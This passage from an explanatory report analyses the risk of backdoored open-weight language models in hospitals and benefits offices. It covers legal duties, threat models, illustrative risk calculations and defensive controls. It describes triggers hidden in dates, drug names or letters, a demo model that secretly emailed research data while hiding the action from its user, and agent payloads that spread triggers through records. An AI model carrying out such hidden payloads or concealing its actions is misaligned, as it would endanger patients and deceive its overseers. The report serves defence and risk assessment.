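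These duties don't apply yet. The 2026 Omnibus, a law amending the Act, postponed them to December 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A hospital that installs a model this year therefore can't assume its supplier has met Article 15.

### A model downloaded for office work

Suppose the hospital group downloads an open-weight model only to help staff with administrative writing. In the EU, whether software is a medical device depends on the purpose its manufacturer intends, and general-purpose software doesn't become one merely because a hospital uses it. US device law also excludes software for a health facility's administrative support. The table shows how the legal position changes as the same model takes on other tasks.

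| Use of the downloaded model | Medical device in the EU? | High-risk under the AI Act? | NHS clinical safety case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes of management meetings | No | No | Probably not |
| Appointment letters | No | No | Probably |
| Discharge summaries without advice | Debatable | Only if a device needing outside assessment | Yes |
| Dose suggestions | Yes | Usually | Yes |
| Triage of emergency patients | Usually | Yes | Yes |
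| Decisions on eligibility for benefits | No | Yes | No |

Of these rules, the NHS standards cover the most office work because they apply according to a product's effect on care. TEWV requires a safety case if a product influences how patients gain access to services, or if incorrect information from it could mislead a health professional. A product used to write appointment letters can meet the first test. If a backdoor changed the dates in letters to patients from one district, some of them could miss cancer treatment without any clinician having seen an error. NHS Digital's *Applicability of DCB 0129 and DCB 0160* recommends the standards wherever a digital product supports health or social care, except for software built into physical devices.

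A bigger danger is that staff change how they use the model after the assessment. A doctor who has the model open for emails may paste in a patient's notes and ask for a summary. Nobody starts a new safety case, because the product is the same. TEWV plans to keep its decisions about scope under review, but that depends on somebody noticing how staff use the model.

Under the AI Act, an organisation that turns a general-purpose system into a high-risk one becomes its provider and takes on all of a provider's duties. The NHS definition of a manufacturer is broad enough to include a hospital that assembles or adapts its own system. So a hospital that connects a downloaded model to its prescribing records could take on the duties of a software company, probably without the staff to carry them out.

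The AI Act's high-risk rules may not cover AI tools that hospitals build for themselves, though these hospitals need oversight most. EU device law lets a hospital make devices for its own patients under certain conditions, without an outside assessment. The AI Act's test for whether a medical product is high-risk depends on that assessment, so a dose-suggestion tool built in-house might not count as high-risk, even though the same tool would if a company sold it.

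A hospital that uses a model only for administration still has general duties under health and safety law, and negligence law applies to harm from a letter as much as to harm from a drug. In the EU, the NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity requires many hospitals to manage risks from their direct suppliers. This may do little to help when the supplier is a public repository with which the hospital has no negotiated contract.

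The model's developer knows far more about the training data but has very few obligations to the hospital. Common open-source licences provide the files "as is" and disclaim liability. The AI Act imposes some duties on developers of general-purpose models, but it requires cybersecurity protection only for the most powerful ones, which it classes as posing "systemic risk". It also exempts many open-source models from some of the paperwork. The duty therefore usually falls on the hospital, which can't inspect the training and has no right to make the developer explain it.

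A hospital can close much of this gap by basing its own rules on what the model can access. A model that can read patient records or send anything to patients would need a safety case that considers deliberate sabotage, even if it was listed as an office tool in the purchase request. A model that only drafts minutes and has no connection to clinical systems could go without one.

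## How does the choice of threat model change the verdict?

The choice of threat model can determine whether an AI model passes a risk threshold or a precautionary rule. In the worked example, which uses only invented numbers, the risk to one hospital group that considers only a tampered download is 1/200 of the British limit for large accidents. For 100 groups that share a model from a hostile developer, the risk is 50 times the limit. An expected-value calculation favors running the model in both cases.

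### Building a threat model

Besides the possible attackers, a threat model for a deployment covers what the organisation wants to protect and what it is taking on trust. The hospital group's might look like this:

| Part of the threat model | The hospital group's answer |
|---|---|
| Assets | Patients' safety, their records, and the ability to keep discharging people |
| Attackers | Someone who alters a copy of the model, someone who poisons its training data, the developer, or a state that directs the developer |
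| Routes for the trigger | A date, the name of a common drug, or a phrase in a referral letter |
| Reach of the payload | Draft summaries and suggested doses, which a clinician signs |
| Trusted without checking | The software that runs the model, and the staff who maintain the server |

The last row is the easiest to leave incomplete. *The Mole in the Model* (David Kaplan, 2026) points out that anyone who can write files to the machine can swap the weights for a backdoored version. On some systems they can also add an adapter, a small file of extra weights that changes how the model behaves. A hospital that checks a signature only when it downloads the model would miss both, so it should check the files again each time the model loads.

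How a trigger gets into patients' records affects how many people an attacker can harm. With no further effort from the attacker, a date reaches every patient and a drug name reaches everyone who takes the drug. A phrase that the attacker has to slip into referral letters reaches far fewer. In the earlier illustrative breakdown, 5,000 triggered records lead to 50 deaths, so an attacker would need to get the phrase into about 100 records to kill one patient. To kill 50, they would need a source that thousands of records share, such as the standard wording of a laboratory report.

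A threat model also helps staff interpret an incident. Goh and colleagues warn that people can mistake a flaw planted before deployment for an attack on the running system. If a wrong dose followed a letter containing a strange phrase, the hospital might block the sender and keep using a backdoored model.

### "We run it on our own servers"

Many organisations run open-weight models on their own servers so that no supplier sees their data. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a law firm's guide for businesses, describes this as a benefit for anyone with sensitive or regulated data. But the organisation then has to handle access control, monitoring and vulnerabilities itself.

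Local hosting is a good defense under a threat model in which the supplier, or somebody on the network, might read patients' records. It does nothing about a backdoor in the weights, because the hospital copies the backdoor onto its own server with the model.

David Kaplan of the security company Origin built a small example of a backdoor by fine-tuning a model with half a billion parameters on about 200 invented conversations, as if it were an assistant at a drug company. The trigger was confidential research data, such as a compound's code, so a researcher could set it off by doing ordinary work. The model then emailed the data to an outside address stored in its weights and gave the researcher a helpful answer that didn't mention the email.

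The email tool was a dummy, the model was tiny, and Origin sells software that monitors this kind of behaviour. The example shows that the attack is possible but is weak evidence of how reliably it would work in a real company. The attack also needed a model with permission to send email, so a hospital model that can't send anything outside the hospital couldn't leak data this way.

### Comparing three attackers

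Suppose first that somebody alters a popular model and uploads the altered copy to a repository. The earlier estimate of the chance of a backdoor in an unsigned copy from an unknown uploader was 1 in 50 or higher. A verified signature lowers that chance to an illustrative 1 in 100,000. Most of the remaining risk is that somebody stole the developer's signing key or that a hospital skipped the check.

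If an outsider poisoned the training data, a signature makes no difference, so the worked case's starting values apply: a 1 in 1,000 chance of a backdoor and a 1 in 10 chance of a trigger each year. The attacker still has to get the trigger into a hospital's records, so an event affects one group at a time.

A signature does not protect against a hostile developer either. The illustrative values for this attacker are a 1 in 100 chance that the backdoor is present and a 1 in 100 chance each year that somebody triggers it in all 100 groups at once.

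A probability of 1 in 100 may be too high. David Kaplan looked for public evidence that any state gives its AI companies a backdoor to install, and found none. But he describes a worrying precedent from cryptography. In 2006 the US standards body NIST approved a random number generator designed by the National Security Agency. Two constants in its specification could be linked by a secret number, and whoever held that number could predict the generator's output. Microsoft researchers showed in 2007 that such a backdoor was possible, and documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 suggested that it was real. NIST withdrew the generator in 2014.

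Someone else had already exploited the same weakness in 2012, when an intruder replaced the constant in firewalls made by Juniper, a network equipment company, and gained a way to eavesdrop. A hospital that trusted a friendly government with a backdoor would also have to trust that government to keep others out of it. The precedent is a good reason to apply this threat model to American developers as well as Chinese ones, though it doesn't show how common such backdoors are.

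| Illustrative values only | Altered copy, signature verified | Outsider poisoned the data | Developer or state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a backdoor is present | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Chance per year of a trigger, if present | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 |
| Event probability per year | 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Groups hit by one event | 1 | 1 | 100 |
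| Deaths per event | 50 | 50 | 5,000 |
| Expected deaths per year in one group | 0.00005 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

On these numbers, poisoned data and a hostile developer pose the same risk to a single hospital group and differ only in the risk they pose to the country as a whole.

The next table gives each rule's verdict. The expected-value rule accepts the model if, on average, it saves more people than it kills. The precautionary rule, in the version used here, rejects any option with a credible way to kill 50 people in one event. The threshold rule uses the British limit of 1 in 5,000 a year for an accident with 50 deaths and lowers it proportionally for larger accidents, so the limit for 500 deaths is 1 in 50,000 a year.

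| Illustrative values only | Altered copy, signature verified | Outsider poisoned the data | Developer or state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Run | Run | Run |
| Precaution | Debatable | Run only with monitoring | Don't share across 100 groups, even with monitoring |
| Threshold, one group | Pass (1/200 of the limit) | Pass (half the limit) | Pass (half the limit) |
| Threshold, 100 groups | Pass (half the limit) | Fail (at least 5 times the limit) | Fail (50 times the limit) |

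### Why the verdicts disagree

The expected-value verdict is the same for every attacker because expected deaths from the backdoor are at most 0.25% of the lives the model saves. This stability makes the verdict hard to believe. Even if everyone knew for certain that the developer had planted a backdoor, with a 1 in 100 chance of a trigger each year, the calculation would still favour running the national model, because it would save 200 lives a year and cause 50 expected deaths.

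Hardly anyone would run hospitals on a model they knew contained a foreign state's backdoor. That refusal may be rational, because the 1 in 100 yearly chance of a trigger is an average over quiet years and crises. A state would be most likely to use the backdoor during a war, when hospitals were already full and staff had the least time to check doses. If the chance of a trigger rose above 4% a year, a model with a known backdoor would be expected to cause more deaths than it prevented.

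The threshold leads to a different verdict for the hostile developer because it leaves out the 200 lives saved, and because patient deaths in 100 hospital groups count as one accident.

Poisoned data also exceeds the limit at the national level. If the shared model has the backdoor, all 100 groups have it, and each has a 1 in 10 chance of a trigger that year. If those chances are independent, at least one group will almost certainly be hit. The chance of an event somewhere in the country is therefore about 1 in 1,000 a year, five times the limit for 50 deaths. The excess is larger if deaths at several hospitals count as one accident. The first group to discover the backdoor could warn the other 99, whereas a trigger date set by the developer would leave no time for a warning.

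When the threat is poisoned data in one group, the precautionary rule is stricter than the threshold because it ignores the 1 in 10,000 figure. Several teams have shown that backdoors are feasible, so 50 deaths count as a credible outcome under the rule, which calls for monitoring that would limit the toll to about four. The British system might lead to the same result in practice, since even a risk within the limit must be as low as reasonably practicable.

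If the threat is a hostile developer, monitoring still leaves about 400 deaths across the country, far above the precautionary rule's limit of 50. On the illustrative numbers, at most 11 groups could share the model under that rule. If the threat is an altered copy, the verdict is debatable because the rule sets no probability below which a threat stops being credible. People would disagree about whether a stolen signing key is too far-fetched to count. A single group that used monitoring would not need to settle that question.

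### Drafts and agents

All of these verdicts assume the model writes text for a clinician to sign. Hospitals could instead let it act on its own as an agent, for example by changing a prescription or sending a referral.

Without sign-off, the illustrative toll in one group rises from 50 deaths to 200. The British limit for 200 deaths is 1 in 20,000 a year. The group's probability is half the limit for 50 deaths but twice the limit for 200, so the group now fails, although the model and its attackers are the same.

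An agent can also remove an outsider's main obstacle. If the agent can write to patients' records, a payload could include copying the trigger into other records, where the model would read it later. One letter containing the trigger might then affect thousands of patients. Nobody has demonstrated this in a hospital, but the agent would need only ordinary permissions to read and write records.

An agent also makes data theft worse. Discovering a pattern of wrong doses within a month is quick, but an agent that can send files could leak 500,000 records in an afternoon, and no one could get them back.

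Goh and colleagues recommend an authorisation gate, a separate check that blocks any action outside the model's permitted scope. They also recommend that a clinician or administrator approve high-impact actions. The gate would stop a model that only writes summaries from emailing records to a stranger, but if a model is allowed to change doses, the clinician is the main protection against a bad dose.

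### How often clinicians catch wrong advice

Clinician sign-off is a less reliable protection than it appears because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's advice without enough checking. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell and colleagues (2017) had medical students prescribe drugs in a simulation. Correct computer advice reduced their errors, but wrong advice led to more errors than no advice.

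Experience only partly protects radiologists from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced group rated about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced group rated about 82% and 45% correctly.

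The worked case assumes that a quarter of harmful doses get past the clinician. If clinicians did no better than those radiologists, between 55% and 80% would get past them, and the illustrative number of deaths in one group would rise from 50 to between 110 and 160. Even the low end of that range would put the group over the British limit.

Checking a dose differs from reading a scan, because a pharmacist who sees ten times the normal amount has a clear rule to apply. A radiologist's rating can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to the computer's suggestion. On the other hand, the radiologists saw the wrong suggestions within a single short experiment. A doctor who has signed thousands of good summaries from the same model will probably check the next one less carefully, and a backdoored model performs well until its trigger appears.

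Hospitals could ask doctors to enter their own dose before seeing the model's. This would reduce the bias but also use up much of the time the model is supposed to save.

### Reducing the severity

The severity of a backdoor is often easier to reduce than its probability, because the probability depends on what someone did to the model or its data, perhaps years ago and in another country.

In the hostile-developer case, the illustrative chance of a backdoor would have to fall fiftyfold, from 1 in 100 to 1 in 5,000, before the national model met the British limit. A clean scan would lower it only about eightfold, even if the scanner detected backdoors as reliably as it did in the laboratory. Microsoft recommends using the scanner as one part of a wider defence.

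Now suppose that an independent dose check stops 90% of the harmful doses that clinicians miss, another invented figure. The national toll falls from 5,000 to 500. If monitoring also exposes the backdoor after a month, the toll is about 42, which satisfies both the British limit and the precautionary rule:

```
5,000 deaths × 1/10 (dose check) × 1/12 (found in a month) ≈ 42
```

That sum assumes the two controls work independently, and they might not. A dose check removes the crudest errors, so the remaining errors are harder to notice. If discovery took three months instead of one, about 125 people would die and the national model would be 25% over the limit.

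The table shows which attackers each control addresses.

| Control | Attackers it helps against | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Verified signature | Someone who altered a copy | Anything already in the signed model |
| Least privilege | All | Misuse of permissions that the task needs |
| Blocked outbound traffic | All, if the payload steals data | Wrong doses, and data hidden in permitted messages |
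| Independent dose check | All, if the payload changes doses | Harmful doses within the normal range |
| Staged rollout | Mainly outsiders whose trigger appears in ordinary records | A date after the rollout ends |
| Tested fallback | All, once staff suspect something | Harm before anyone suspects |

Least privilege should come first, since withholding a permission the model never needed has little downside. Blocking outbound traffic works similarly. The server can contact only addresses on a short approved list, so an address hidden in the weights is useless even if the hospital doesn't know it exists.

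The dose check must not share the model's weaknesses, so a plain drug database with maximum doses is better than a second language model, which might have learned from the same poisoned pages. A determined developer could read the same database and keep every payload just below the maximum. That would limit the harm but not prevent it, because a dose that is normal for most adults can be dangerous for someone with failing kidneys.

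Staged rollout means starting with a few hospitals and adding more as evidence accumulates. It catches ordinary errors well, but a year without problems is almost no evidence against a backdoor planted by a hostile developer. On the illustrative numbers, such a year lowers the chance of a backdoor from 1 in 100 to 1 in 101. Staging is more useful for updates, because if hospitals install a new version at different times, a backdoor in it can't affect them all in the first week.

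A tested fallback, such as staff who still know how to write summaries, lets a hospital switch off the model without hesitating. If a backdoor were active in all 100 groups, each day's delay in switching it off would lead to about 14 deaths on the illustrative numbers. Going without a clean model would lead to about one death every two days. Switching the model off for a day is therefore worthwhile whenever the chance of an active backdoor exceeds about 4%, and an unexplained cluster of wrong doses might well justify that much suspicion.

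### The Microsoft and NVIDIA guidance

In October 2026, Microsoft and NVIDIA published joint guidance on these decisions, *Risk Management for Open-Weight Models in Enterprise*. Scovetta (2026) announced it for Microsoft in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*. Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026) describes the guidance as a taxonomy of risks with evaluations to measure them.

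The guidance starts from something close to a threat model. According to the guidance, as quoted by Help Net Security, "Weight openness alone does not determine an AI system's risk," because the risk also depends on the use and the safeguards. Scovetta told the outlet that organisations need to understand what they use a model for and what could go wrong there. The guidance divides possible problems into 30 types in five categories: cybersecurity, data protection, content, human-AI interaction, and bias.

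These categories describe kinds of harm, so they are more useful for listing payloads than for listing attackers. A hospital would still have to decide whether to distrust the developer.

The two companies' practical advice covers more than one attacker. To address altered copies, an organisation should record the integrity of any unsigned model as an open risk. The companies also warn that fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its built-in protections without affecting its performance on tasks. For problems that checks before deployment miss, they recommend layers of controls that an organisation can update quickly, including input filters, output moderation, access restrictions and human oversight, because retraining a model and distributing new weights may be too slow.

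They also advise watching for new variants of a model, changes to the repositories that distribute it, and newly reported vulnerabilities. Speed matters because attackers can read the same vulnerability reports. Later papers in the series will cover the systems and applications built around a model, where most of the controls that limit severity belong.

On 1 December NVIDIA followed this with Model Risk Bench, a set of evaluation and training tools developed with Microsoft and other partners. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* reports that the taxonomy is now also part of a public index that compares models on harmful and legitimate requests. The index helps people choose a model that refuses dangerous requests, but a backdoored model could also score well. Both companies also profit when businesses adopt AI, and NVIDIA is buying Hugging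 Face, so they have little reason to recommend doing without a model, though that doesn't make their advice wrong.

### A public benefits office

A benefits office needs a different threat model, because the harm is slower and people can appeal. Suppose an office uses a model to decide 200,000 claims a year, and a backdoor makes the model wrongly refuse 8 in 10 claims from one district. If that district files 1 in 100 of all claims, the model wrongly refuses 1,600 people a year, or about 133 a month.

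If one in ten affected people appeals, the office receives about 13 extra appeals a month from the same district. Those appeals give the office a warning that the hospital lacks, because a patient who gets a slightly wrong dose rarely knows it. But the warning works only if somebody sorts the appeals by district and tells the people who run the model. The Robodebt scheme continued despite years of complaints.

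Once the office finds the backdoor, it can repay the money, including to people who never appealed, but it can't reverse an eviction or a winter without heating. A cheap precaution is to keep paying existing benefits until a person has reviewed the model's decision to stop them. New claimants have no payments to continue, so they need a quick human review or an emergency payment.

The attackers are different too. Claimants write much of what the model reads, so a criminal could put the trigger in an application form. The most profitable payload would approve false claims, and the people who received the money wouldn't appeal. An office that relied on appeals would therefore miss the fraud, so it should also have people check a random sample of approvals. Compared with the hospital case, an attack is probably more likely but less severe.

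The British limit is little use here because it is measured in deaths. The office would need a limit in other units, such as the number of households left without income for more than a month. The precautionary case for refusing the model altogether is also weaker, since back payments can repair much of the harm. That case is strongest for decisions that could make someone homeless before an appeal is heard.

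### Choosing a threat model to get an answer

Because the verdict depends so much on the threat model, people can pick the one that gives the answer they want, and checking the arithmetic won't reveal this. With the illustrative numbers, a supplier could consider only altered copies in one hospital group and report a risk of 1/200 of the limit. A rival could consider only a hostile developer and all 100 groups, and report a risk of 50 times the limit. The results differ by a factor of 10,000, although both calculations are correct.

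A less obvious trick is to judge each attacker separately. For one hospital group, each of the three passes the limit of 1 in 5,000 a year for 50 deaths. But the hospital faces all of them at once:

```
1/1,000,000 + 1/10,000 + 1/10,000 = 0.000201 a year
limit = 1/5,000                   = 0.000200 a year
```

The total is just over the limit. The hospital should add up the risks from all the attackers before comparing them with any limit, though the total will still omit any attacker nobody thought of.

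No threat model can include every attacker, so leaving one out isn't dishonest in itself. The organisation should state whom it has left out, why, and what would follow if that were a mistake. It might write, for example, "We assume that the developer is honest. If it isn't, the national risk is 50 times the limit." A named manager should sign this statement. It helps keep the hospital from adopting a supplier's assumption without noticing, though it doesn't make the model any safer.

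Outside reviewers should be free to add attackers to the threat model, and they shouldn't be selling the model or the controls. David Kaplan concludes that monitoring a model's actions is the only safeguard left, which is what Origin's product does. His advice to monitor actions is sensible, but he gives too little credit to controls that prevent them, such as withholding the email tool. A reviewer from a company that sells scanners might make the opposite mistake.

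It also helps to agree on the threat model before choosing a product, because once a hospital has signed a contract, its managers have a reason to think a hostile developer is implausible.

The assessment needs an expiry date, perhaps a year away, because attackers' methods and the hospital's uses both change. The hospital should reassess sooner if the model gets a new version, more hospitals start sharing it, or a backdoor is confirmed in a related model. Goh and colleagues add the case where a model passes the early checks and then fails a later one. They advise escalating the case instead of simply rejecting the model, because the failure may be a sign of a sophisticated attack. Escalation also matters because other hospitals may already be running the same file.

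A hospital should also reassess the risk before granting the model a new permission, even if the next review is months away. On the illustrative numbers, letting the model change orders without sign-off immediately moves one hospital group from half the limit to twice the limit.
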